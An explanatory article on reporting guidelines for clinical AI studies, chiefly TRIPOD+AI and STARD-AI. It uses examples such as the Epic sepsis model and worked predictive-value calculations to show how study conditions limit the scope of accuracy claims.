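# Clinical AI Reporting Guidelines and the Scope of Machine Learning Claims

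## What a reporting guideline is and what limits a claim

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what researchers have to state when they publish a particular kind of study. Medical researchers have written such checklists since the 1990s, and have more recently written versions for studies of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read scans, estimate a patient's risk of disease or advise a doctor on treatment. TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI, CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI apply to different kinds of clinical study, and REFORMS applies to any science that uses machine learning. Readers need all of these guidelines because a result holds for the conditions of the study that produced it, and a reader who doesn't know those conditions can't tell how much further it might hold.

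### The scope of a claim

Suppose a paper concludes that "the model detects the disease with 95% accuracy". Accuracy is the share of people the model classifies correctly. If 5% of the people in the study have the disease, a program that labels everyone healthy detects none of them but is still 95% accurate.

Perhaps the researchers meant something better: the model flags 95% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). In a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, a positive result is then right 95% of the time. Now move the model to a screening programme where one person in 100 is ill. Out of 10,000 people, it flags 95 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are well, so a positive result is right about 16% of the time. Neither the model nor its error rates have changed. (Even this is generous, because it assumes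 that the error rates survive the move, and early disease in a screening programme can be harder to spot than the advanced disease that fills a specialist clinic.)

So the reader needs to know which patients and which clinic. The sentence also leaves out what the researchers compared the model's answers with, which could be a biopsy or one radiologist's opinion, and whether the model worked alone on stored images or a doctor saw its output before deciding. Developers also update software, so the version in the study may not be the version a hospital can buy.

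The scope of a claim is the people or inputs, the setting, the outcome and the system version for which the authors assert their conclusion. The setting includes the place, who used the system and at what point in a patient's care. With its scope filled in, the imaginary sentence might read, "version 2.1, run without a doctor on scans from adults whom family doctors had referred to two hospital clinics, flagged 95% of the cases that biopsy later confirmed". A hospital manager could check this sentence against her own clinic.

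Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." They use "evaluation" where most of the field uses "validation". They say this avoids ambiguity, but it also removes a word that tempts people to treat the result of a test in one place as a permanent property of the model.

### What a reporting guideline is, and what it isn't

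Medical papers have long left out information that readers need. *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) cites a check of 80 trials and systematic reviews that a journal for primary-care physicians had summarised in one year. Forty-one of the original articles described the treatment inadequately, so a doctor who believed the result would have struggled to act on it.

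Moher and colleagues define a reporting guideline as a checklist, flow diagram or explicit text, developed using an explicit method, that guides authors in reporting one type of research. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* describes its contents as the minimum information a reader needs to understand the paper, a researcher to repeat the study, a doctor to make a decision and a reviewer to include the study in a systematic review. The medical journal BMJ, in *Reporting guidelines*, tells authors to upload a completed checklist with their manuscript, listing the page on which each item appears.

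Risk-of-bias tools do a different job from reporting guidelines, though people often confuse the two. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a risk-of-bias tool for prediction models, which estimate the probability that a person has or will get a condition. An assessor, usually someone other than the author, answers 18 questions about how the researchers evaluated the model, covering the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The assessor then judges the risk of bias, meaning the potential for a systematic error in the estimate of performance for the target population (the people to whom the result is supposed to apply). The assessor also judges applicability, which is whether the study is relevant to the population, setting and use that the assessor has in mind. In judging applicability, a reader checks whether her own conditions fall within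 the scope of the authors' claim, meaning the conditions for which they assert it.

A reporting guideline and a quality appraisal tool can lead to opposite verdicts on the same paper. Suppose researchers openly report that they tested their model on some of the same patients whose records they had used to build it. The reporting is exemplary, but the evidence is poor because the model has already learnt from those patients and its score will probably be too high. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising quality, and they refer readers who want one to PROBAST. People still confuse the two. *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network*, a 2026 review, lists the lack of a scoring system for risk of bias as a defect of CLAIM, which is a reporting checklist for medical imaging.

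A study protocol is the plan researchers write before they collect or analyse the data. Anyone who has both the protocol and the paper can check whether the researchers changed the outcome they planned to measure. Protocols have their own reporting guidelines, including SPIRIT-AI for trials of AI.

A regulator has the legal power to keep a device off the market or restrict the uses for which a company may sell it. A reporting guideline such as TRIPOD+AI has no legal force and relies mostly on editors, who can send a manuscript back. That is weak enforcement, but there may be little else, since Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as largely unregulated.

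### How researchers make one

Moher and colleagues lay out 18 steps for developing a reporting guideline. The developers first check that no existing guideline will do, review the literature for evidence of bad reporting, and raise money. Based on figures in the 2010 guidance, a new guideline costs roughly 120,000 Canadian dollars, most of it for bringing 20 to 30 people together for a meeting. Before the meeting, the organisers run a Delphi survey, in which they send a questionnaire to a panel of experts, revise it based on the answers, and send it out again. The survey lets people who can't attend the meeting take part and gives those who can time to think beforehand.

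TRIPOD+AI followed this pattern fairly closely. Its steering group announced the project in April 2019. Gary Collins and Karel Moons drafted a list of items from the 2015 version of TRIPOD, other checklists and the literature, and the steering group cut it to 65 candidates. In the first Delphi round, in spring 2021, 170 of 292 invited people rated each candidate on a four-step scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". The group kept items that at least 70% rated desirable or essential, and dropped, merged or reworded the rest. In the second round, 200 of 395 invited people rated 59 items, with a link to the first round's ratings. In July 2022, 28 people met online to consider 17 items that were new, reworded or still short of agreement. After discussing each item, they had one minute to vote on it. The BMJ published the guideline in April 2024.

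The steering group made an exception to the 70% rule for an item on patient and public involvement. The item reached 69% in the second round, but the group kept it for the meeting, and it is now item 19.

This kind of agreement reflects the views of the people who answered. Of the 200 in the second round, 123 were in Europe and one was in Africa, and three gave patient representation as their field. They agreed that readers need the information, but a vote can't establish whether papers that contain it mislead readers less. Moher and colleagues therefore want empirical evidence behind each item where any exists. Their example comes from the original CONSORT checklist for randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Its developers included an item on allocation concealment (hiding from the people who enrol patients which treatment comes next) based on an empirical study.

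After the meeting, the developers write the final text, preferably with a document that explains each item, and try out the checklist. The CONSORT-AI group piloted its draft with 34 people and then changed only the wording. However, Moher and colleagues cite a review of 81 guidelines that found their development was often inadequate, and *AI in Healthcare*, a post about a review of guidelines for medical AI, describes some that experts wrote without any consensus procedure.

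The EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research) coordinates work on reporting guidelines. It maintains a database of guidelines, offers training, and keeps a register of guidelines in preparation. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) counted at least 84 on that register in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*. Separate groups of researchers develop the guidelines, and journals decide whether to enforce them. An entry in the database, such as the one for TRIPOD+AI, links a guideline to its earlier versions, its specialised extensions and any form for measuring adherence.

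### Parents, extensions and replacements

Most of the AI guidelines are based on an older checklist for the same type of study without AI. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) covers randomised trials. STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy) covers studies that compare a test's results with the best available diagnosis, and TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis) covers prediction models.

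An extension adds to a parent guideline, which stays in force. Someone reporting a randomised trial of an AI system works through the 25 items of CONSORT 2010 and 14 more, on matters such as the algorithm's version and the handling of input data. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise builds on STARD 2015. TRIPOD+AI instead replaces its parent. Collins and colleagues wanted one checklist for prediction models, whether built with machine learning or ordinary regression, and they tell authors to stop using the 2015 list. DECIDE-AI and REFORMS have no single parent.

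| Guideline | Type of study | Year | Items | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Development or evaluation of a prediction model | 2024 | 27 (52 with sub-items) | Replaces TRIPOD 2015 |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy of an AI-based test | 2025 | 18 new or modified, building on the 30 of STARD 2015 | Extends STARD 2015 |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial of an intervention with an AI component | 2020 | 14, on top of the 25 of CONSORT 2010 | Extends CONSORT 2010 |
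| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale evaluation of AI decision support in live clinical use | 2022 | 17 specific to AI, 10 generic | None |
| REFORMS | Research in any field that uses machine learning to support a scientific claim | 2024 | 32 | None |

The item counts are a poor measure of how demanding each checklist is. One item can contain several requirements, and an extension's count means little without the count for the guideline it extends.

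### How researchers count adherence

Adherence is the degree to which published reports contain what a guideline requires. There are two ways to count it:

- adherence of one report = items the report satisfies ÷ items that apply to it
- adherence to one item = reports that satisfy the item ÷ reports to which it applies

Heus, Damen and colleagues (2019), in *Uniformity in measuring adherence to reporting guidelines*, set out how to score adherence to TRIPOD 2015. They split each item into elements that an assessor can answer with yes or no. The item on study setting has three: the type of setting, the number of centres and their location. A report usually satisfies an item only if it supplies every element that applies, so one that omits the centres' location fails the item even if it gives the other two elements. The number of items scored also varies. It is 30 for a paper that only develops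 a model and 36 for one that also tests it externally, minus any that don't apply in a particular case. Heus and colleagues found items with phrases such as "if relevant" the hardest to score, because assessors must judge whether the item applies.

The two counts can give different impressions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a 2025 review, scored 28 studies against TRIPOD+AI and found average adherence of 60% per report. All 28 met the requirement on limitations, but only 4 met the one that the reviewers labelled "generalizability or external validation". The generalizability item is the more informative one about scope, and the 60% average does not show how few studies met it.

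Percentages from different reviews are also hard to compare. In *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, Puljak (2019) points out that a total score gives every item equal weight, so a missing funding statement lowers the score as much as a missing outcome definition, and that no one has validated the checklists as measuring instruments. Logullo and colleagues found that some reviewers scored items yes or no, while others used scales of up to five points. There is also no agreed pass mark, so the reviewers in a 2025 review of blood tests in prostate cancer chose their own, 75%. A standard form helps with some of this. De Kanter, Kaul and colleagues provide one in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025), which breaks the new checklist into 136 elements and has separate forms for papers that develop a model, evaluate one or do both.

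In any reporting guideline, a satisfied item shows only that the authors stated something. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors can satisfy the protocol item by saying either where to find the protocol or that they never prepared one, but only the first answer lets a reader check for a change of plan. TRIPOD 2015 includes an item on giving an overall interpretation of the results. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (2018) found 96% adherence to that item, in a sample where the median publication satisfied 44% of the items. The 96% figure doesn't show whether the interpretations were sound.

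An assessor filling in the adherence form could also give the same score to two papers whose claims differ in scope. For example, two papers might report on the same model, with the same patients from two hospitals, the same tables and the same paragraph of limitations. One concludes that the model worked in those two hospitals, while the other recommends it for routine use everywhere, which is a form of what researchers call spin.

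## TRIPOD+AI: studies of prediction models

A reader needs the details listed in TRIPOD+AI to judge whether the broader of those two conclusions holds at her own hospital. The guideline covers prediction models, which use facts about a person (predictors) such as age, blood pressure and test results. Researchers publish thousands of these models every year. According to Collins and colleagues, they published at least 731 studies of models for covid-19 in the first 12 months of the pandemic. A doctor may therefore have several models to choose from for the same condition, with little information beyond the papers.

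The original TRIPOD checklist of 2015 had 37 items, of which 25 applied to every study, six only to papers that developed a model and six only to papers that tested one. Its developers mainly had regression models in mind, which authors can print as equations. Many machine learning models don't reduce to a simple equation, and sometimes readers can't tell which predictors they use. TRIPOD+AI therefore asks for the code, a programming interface or some other means of running the model on new patients. It also adds items on sharing data and code, and on fairness, meaning that a model doesn't discriminate against people because of attributes such as age, ethnicity, sex or social position. Collins and colleagues didn't consider language models when they wrote the checklist, but a separate extension, TRIPOD-LLM, covers them.

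### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model's predictions separate people who have the outcome from people who don't. Researchers usually report it as the c statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same number as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Pick at random one person with the outcome and one without. The c statistic is the probability that the person with the outcome has the higher score, counting a tie as half:

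c = P(score with outcome > score without outcome) + ½ P(equal scores)

A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

Calibration is the agreement between the model's estimated probabilities and observed outcomes. If 100 people each get an estimate of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome. Collins and colleagues recommend checking this with a plot of observed outcomes against estimated ones. A cruder summary is the O/E ratio, the observed number of cases divided by the expected number, based on the model's estimates.

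A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every probability doesn't change the ranking or the c statistic, but a patient whose risk is 20% now gets an estimate of 10%. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* gives an example from primary care. Sepsis is a disordered response to infection in which the organs begin to fail. A simplified version of the model, tested on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, had a respectable c statistic of 0.80. But its O/E ratio was 1.4, so 14 patients had sepsis for every 10 cases the model predicted. It would work fairly well for deciding which patients to see first, but a doctor who used it to send home everyone below a 5% risk would send home more sick people than she expected.

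### The items that limit a claim

Item 1 of TRIPOD+AI covers the title, which should identify the target population, the outcome and whether the study develops or evaluates a model. The full title of the Dutch paper does all of this, since it also mentions adult primary care patients, development and external validation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the outcome and the kind of study but no population, so someone scanning search results wouldn't learn that the patients were hospital inpatients.

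Item 3b requires authors to describe the target population again, in more detail, along with the model's purpose in the care pathway and its intended users. Items 5a, 6a and 6b cover the people they actually studied. Authors have to describe the source of the data (a trial, a registry, routine records), why they used it and how representative it is, as well as the type of setting, the number and location of centres, and the eligibility criteria. Eligibility criteria can narrow a result without anyone noticing. For example, if researchers drop every patient who never had a blood test, their result is about patients who looked ill enough for someone to order one.

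A reader can compare item 3b with these three to see how the people a model is meant for differ from the people in the data. I think this is the most useful comparison in the checklist, and authors need perhaps a paragraph to make it possible.

Item 8a calls for a clear definition of the outcome and its time horizon, including how and when it was assessed. This definition can affect performance as much as the model does. For most of the outcomes the Dutch researchers tried, the c statistic was between 0.7 and 0.8. When they used the model to predict admission to intensive care within 72 hours or death within 30 days, it fell to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

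Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers who test a model on different data from those they built it on should report any differences in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors (item 16) and compare how the important variables are distributed in the two datasets (item 20c). The Dutch team also tested their model at a second hospital, an academic centre in the north of the country, where the c statistic was 0.70 instead of 0.80. At the first hospital, 37% of the patients had sepsis under an older definition (Sepsis-2), while 26% at the second had it under a newer one (Sepsis-3). The hospital, the mix of patients and the definition all changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them, and readers would not know this if the paper had left out the definitions.

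Studies should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as men and women (item 23a). Items 12d and 23b cover heterogeneity, or variation in performance between clusters such as hospitals or countries. An average c statistic of 0.80 over ten hospitals could come from ten hospitals at 0.80, or from five at 0.90 and five at 0.70. In the second case, a manager at an eleventh hospital would be much less sure what performance to expect there. Under item 12d, authors should describe "if and how" they handled and quantified heterogeneity. But item 23b begins with "if examined", so authors who pool ten hospitals and never look at them separately have nothing to report under it.

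In the discussion, authors should report the study's limitations and their effect on generalisability (item 26), and next steps for research, with a view to where the model applies (item 27c). The checklist has no instruction to keep conclusions within the conditions tested. Collins and colleagues hope that fuller reporting will reduce overinterpretation, but the checklist works towards this indirectly, by giving readers the means to notice it. Their separate 13-item list for abstracts is weaker still. It covers the setting, the eligibility criteria and an overall interpretation of the results, but not limitations, so an abstract can satisfy every item and leave the limitations to the full paper.

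### Why no model is "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) had already made the remark about validated models the title of a paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, and three of its four authors also worked on TRIPOD+AI. The remark follows quite directly from the items above, though it sounds provocative when so many papers announce that they have validated something. A c statistic describes how a model performed in particular patients, in a particular setting and period, with a particular definition of the outcome. The number can change if any of these changes, so no single test can permanently establish that a model is valid.

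*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* also criticizes the word "validation" because it suggests that a model has reached some agreed level of usefulness, and people may even take it to mean approval for clinical use. Many models that have been through some form of validation still perform poorly, most often in calibration.

The word "validation" covers very different tests. Internal validation means testing a model on the population it came from, for example by setting aside a fifth of the patients, or by cross-validation, which repeats this with a different fifth each time. This guards against a model that has only memorised its training data, but it doesn't test the model at a new hospital. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* (Solano-Sandi, Gallegos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of models for sarcopenia, the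 loss of muscle strength and mass that often comes with age. Only seven included an external test. None of the 13 studies with fewer than 200 participants had one, and two of those reported AUCs of 0.94 and 0.975, the first from 30 people.

Even "externally validated" can mean different things. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of seven models for patients with an infection related to peritoneal dialysis, found that either one (14%) or three (43%) were externally validated, depending on how strictly the term is defined.

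Testing a model is useful even if no test ever validates it, because evidence accumulates across tests. A model that has performed about equally well in twenty varied hospitals is more likely to perform well in the next one than a model with a single good result. A model whose results vary widely, such as the sepsis model that Epic Systems built into its hospital software, needs a local test before anyone relies on it.

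### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells electronic health record software, and its sepsis model uses the record to score each patient repeatedly during a stay so that staff can act before the patient deteriorates. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that version on 38,455 stays in their hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and about one alert in eight was correct.

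*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 when the first version of the model was tested externally at other hospitals. The lowest value means the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance, and the highest matches the top of Epic's range.

These numbers don't prove that Epic miscalculated. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that the prevalence of sepsis in a dataset and the criteria for a case strongly influence measured performance. A patient who stays for a week also receives many scores, and an evaluator can use the highest as the model's prediction for that patient or treat every score as a separate prediction. The two methods measure different things and can give different AUCs for the same model in the same hospital.

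In November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression model with the same fixed coefficients for every customer. The second is a collection of decision trees that each site trains on local data, with Sepsis-3 as the outcome. Two hospitals that both run "version 2" may therefore be running different models, so the version number alone no longer identifies the system.

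The multicentre study of this updated model covered 227,091 inpatient encounters in four large US health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with high variability between institutions. A low share of its alerts were correct, and the alert burden was heavy. The AUC range is higher than the older 0.47 to 0.83, perhaps because Epic fixed the model, but the two ranges come from different hospitals. A fair comparison would run both versions on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

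Here is roughly what each result allows someone to claim:

- **Epic's own figure:** in the records Epic analysed, and with sepsis as Epic defined it, version 1 ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it in 76% to 83% of pairs.
- **The Michigan evaluation:** among patients admitted to one academic hospital, version 1 did so in 63% of pairs, and most of its alerts at the threshold tested were false.
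- **The four-system evaluation:** among inpatients of four large US health systems, version 2 did so in 82% to 92% of pairs, depending on the institution, with many false alerts.

None of these supports the claim that the Epic model detects sepsis in hospital patients. They also don't cover patients who have just arrived at an emergency department, which is presumably why Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) ran a separate test in two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). The four-system study advises hospitals to test the model locally, which is sound advice because its results vary so much.

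### How far authors comply

Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored 53 studies of models that predict how covid-19 patients will fare. The average study satisfied 34% of the applicable items. The 31 studies that used conventional statistics averaged 38%, and the 22 that used machine learning averaged 28%.

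Partheniadis and colleagues scored conventional studies on TRIPOD 2015 and machine learning studies on TRIPOD+AI, which requires more, so their review can't show that machine learning researchers report their work less well, although its title suggests this. On the item about interpreting the results, adherence was 97% in the conventional group and 0% in the machine learning group. The 0% probably doesn't mean that all 22 machine learning studies failed to interpret their results, because the newer item also covers fairness, and a paper that never mentions fairness fails it. The item on data sources was met by 90% of conventional studies and 23% of machine learning studies, but only TRIPOD+AI requires the rationale and representativeness of the data. Machine learning studies did better on eligibility criteria, with 64% against 42%, though in groups this small that may be chance.

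Another problem is that all 53 studies were published between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI appeared in April 2024, so none could have followed it. Partheniadis and colleagues acknowledge this and warn readers to be careful with the overall comparison. The 38% is harder to excuse, because the 2015 checklist had been available for years. Only 16 of the 53 studies reported following TRIPOD, and seven supplied a completed checklist.

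These objections do not affect the finding that only three of the 53 papers adequately reported how their two sets of patients differed. Every paper had two sets to compare, because the reviewers included only studies that had tested their model externally. Readers of the other 50 papers would struggle to tell whether the external test was difficult or nearly repeated the original one.

Reviews of other conditions give higher figures. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored 30 studies of oesophageal cancer treatment on a modified, 56-item version of TRIPOD+AI, and the median study satisfied 65% of the items. The table compares its results for the items on scope with those for the covid-19 machine learning studies and the sarcopenia studies.

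| TRIPOD+AI item | Covid-19, machine learning (22 studies) | Oesophageal cancer (30 studies) | Sarcopenia (28 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: population and outcome in title | 14% | 87% | 100% |
| 3b: target population, purpose, users | 9% | 83% | 100% |
| 5a: data source and representativeness | 23% | 97% | 100% |
| 6a: setting and centres | 73% | 80% | 100% |
| 6b: eligibility | 64% | 87% | 100% |
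| 8a: outcome and time horizon | 36% | 77% | 100% |
| 12d: handling of variation between sites | Not applicable | 36% | 7% |
| 16: development and evaluation data compared | 9% | 63% | Not given |
| 20c: distributions compared | Not applicable | 90% | Not given |
| 23a: performance, including subgroups | 0% | 87% | Not given |
| 23b: results by site | Not applicable | 43% | 4% |
| 26: limitations | 86% | 97% | 100% |
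| 27c: next steps, applicability | 55% | 93% | 93–96% |

Adherence to item 3b ranges from 9% to 100%. Some of this variation may come from the papers themselves, since researchers wrote the covid-19 studies in a hurry and half of the sarcopenia studies date from 2025 or 2026, when TRIPOD+AI was available. But the assessors probably also scored differently. Partheniadis and colleagues passed an item only if the paper supplied every applicable element, whereas Solano-Sandi and colleagues marked each item as reported or not reported. If one team scored a sample of the other's papers, we could see how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

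Reporting on the heterogeneity items was poor wherever reviewers scored them, but the figures are less reliable than they appear. Items 12d and 23b in the checklist both concern variation between clusters. Solano-Sandi and colleagues instead describe 12d as a comparison of humans with AI and 23b as performance across subgroups, so their 7% and 4% may measure something else. Partheniadis and colleagues marked both items as not applicable for every machine learning study, even though 87% of the models in their full sample used data from several centres. Item 12d covers whether a study dealt with heterogeneity at all, so a multicentre study that ignored it should arguably have failed. In the oesophageal cancer review, 18 of the 30 studies were single-centre, so variation between sites couldn't arise in them.

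*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a cancer review, found that only 4 of 28 studies met the item on "generalizability or external validation" and 5 dealt with heterogeneity. In the same paragraph, it reports that 17 satisfied "external validation", but does not explain how this differs from the first item.

The exact percentages deserve little trust, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Nearly every paper has a paragraph on limitations, but far fewer break down their results by site, which would be more useful to a hospital manager deciding whether to use a model. The difference isn't surprising, because stating a limitation takes one sentence ("our findings may not generalise to other settings"), while a breakdown requires data from several sites and a willingness to show results from the worst one.

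### PROBAST+AI and the reader's own patients

Even when a study is fully reported, readers must decide whether it applies to their own patients. PROBAST+AI provides a procedure for this. Moons and colleagues divided the tool into one part for model development and another for model evaluation.

The assessor first writes down her own question, specifying the patients, setting, available predictors and outcome. She then compares the study with that question and rates her concern about applicability as low, high or unclear for the participants, the predictors and the outcome. She assesses the analysis only for risk of bias.

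A study's applicability depends on the reader's question, so authors can't certify it themselves. For example, the four-system study of Epic's second version used inpatients, so the manager of an emergency department, whose patients have just arrived, would have high concern about participants. She should also be concerned about the predictors, which include nursing assessments and medication records, because some of these may not exist in a patient's first hour. The outcome raises little concern if her department defines sepsis by Sepsis-3. A manager of inpatient wards could read the same paper and have low concern about participants, predictors and outcome.

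*Systematic review of clinical prediction models to support the diagnosis of asthma* used the original PROBAST in this way. The reviewers wanted models for primary care and assessed seven. Their concern about the predictors was low for every model, but their concern about the participants was high for four and unclear for two. Only one model fitted the question on all three counts, and all seven had a high risk of bias.

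A relevant study can therefore still report unreliable results. The review of sexual health in cancer care rated all 28 of its studies at low risk of bias for participants, predictors and outcome, but at high risk for analysis.

Reviewers using PROBAST+AI need the information that TRIPOD+AI covers, and when a paper omits it they may have to give an "unclear" rating. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity* reviewed models that estimate the risk of heart damage from a group of cancer drugs. Some papers didn't specify when the researchers had collected the predictors or assessed the outcome, so the reviewers rated their applicability unclear. A doctor who wants to know before treatment which patients are at risk can't use a model whose predictors might come from blood tests taken after treatment began. Items 8a and 9b of TRIPOD+AI cover this timing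 for outcomes and predictors, respectively.

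## STARD-AI: studies of diagnostic accuracy

TRIPOD+AI covers models that estimate a probability. Many medical AI systems instead give a classification, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", and STARD-AI is the checklist for studies of how often those classifications are right. The two types of system overlap, because a classification is often a probability with a cut-off applied. The 2021 plan for STARD-AI, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, suggests using TRIPOD for studies that mainly develop, test or update a model of an individual's probability of developing a condition.

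### One test checked against another

In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers compare the results of two tests in the same patients. The index test is the one under evaluation, here the AI system. The reference standard is the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition, such as a biopsy. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, reserve the term "gold standard" for error-free reference standards, which are rare.

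Researchers summarise the comparison as sensitivity (the share of ill people the test flags) and specificity (the share of well people it clears). A doctor with a positive result in front of her wants the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill, and for that she also needs the prevalence, which is the share of the people tested who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

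Here is what happens when a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity meets three different groups of 1,000 people.

| Prevalence | Ill people flagged | Well people flagged | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% | 99.9% |

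The 99.9% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, since 99% of those people were well to begin with. Whether the 8% is good enough depends on what follows a positive result. Having 99 false alarms per 1,000 people may be tolerable if the next step is a cheap second test, but not if it is surgery.

### When the error rates move as well

The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while the population changes, but the evidence supports Bossuyt and colleagues' view that "sensitivity and specificity are not fixed test properties". Some teaching material makes the same simplification as the table. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, tells readers to treat the two as inherently stable and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces part of the confusion to the usual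 definition of sensitivity, which refers to "individuals who have" the disease without specifying the population they belong to.

This variation is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how it arises in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are a matter of degree and are diagnosed using a cutoff, such as a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Any measurement has some error, so a person whose true value is 7.1 can easily measure below the cutoff, while a person at 12 almost never will. The test's error rates therefore depend on how many of the people tested are close to the cutoff. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most of the women are either plainly pregnant or not pregnant, than in the wider community, where some are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

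Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example that separates this effect from the effect of prevalence. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats, about 10% of whom have one. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In that study, about 96% of positive results would be correct. The doctor knows that infection is rarer among his own patients, so he recalculates using 10% and gets 78%. But a second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers the figure to 50%. The doctor was right to correct for prevalence, but his estimate was still far too high because the first study had compared obviously infected people with orthopaedic patients.

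Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies), in which about one in three showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every percentage-point rise in prevalence. If the relationship were linear, raising prevalence from 10% to 50% would lower specificity by 4 to 20 points. In the other two-thirds, the effect may have been small, or there may have been too few studies to detect it.

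AI developers can get this wrong especially easily because they often work from image collections that someone else selected. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, datasets that vendors put together may contain more cases of obvious disease, or images taken under better conditions, than a routine screening programme would produce.

### What STARD-AI adds to STARD 2015

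Sounderajah and colleagues published STARD-AI in September 2025, after a Delphi process with more than 240 participants. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items, or 48 counting lettered parts separately. Of those 48, 30 are unchanged, four are reworded and 14 are new. *AUDIT-AI*, a plan for testing software that detects AI-written papers, includes a line-by-line mapping that labels the same 18 changes. The table lists the items most relevant to scope.

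| What authors report | Item | Since STARD 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and place in the workflow | 3 | Reworded |
| Eligibility of patients and of data | 7 | Reworded |
| Source of the data | 11 | New |
| Who labelled the data, and how | 12 | New |
| Training, validation, testing and external evaluation, with sample sizes | 15b | New |
| Cut-off for a positive result | 15c | Unchanged |
| End user and expertise required | 15d | New |
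| Reference standard and reason for choosing it | 16a, 16b | Unchanged |
| Analyses of variation in accuracy | 21 | Unchanged |
| Analyses of errors, bias and fairness | 23 | New |
| Severity of disease, and other diagnoses in people without it | 26a, 26b | Unchanged |
| Whether the data match the intended population | 28 | New |
| How external data differ from development data | 29 | New |
| Limitations, including generalisability | 33 | Unchanged |
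| Implications for practice, including intended use | 34 | Unchanged |

**Intended use.** Under item 3, authors state what the system is for, whether it is new or established, and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. Under item 15d, they also state who will use it and how much expertise those users need. Bossuyt and colleagues distinguish tests by whether they are used for triage before another test, replace that test, or add to it. A test can be accurate enough for one role but not another. For example, false alarms are tolerable in a program that moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's pile, because she will read every scan anyway. The program's mistakes matter more if it replaces her, because no one then checks its results.

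**Eligibility.** The 2015 item read only "Eligibility criteria". Under STARD-AI, authors list inclusion and exclusion criteria for patients and, separately, for data, in the order they applied them. This matters because researchers can include a patient but exclude her scan. Suppose 100 patients at a clinic have the disease, and the software can't read 10 of their scans. If it flags 81 of the other 90, the paper can correctly report a sensitivity of 90% for readable scans, but the software has found only 81% of the clinic's patients with the disease.

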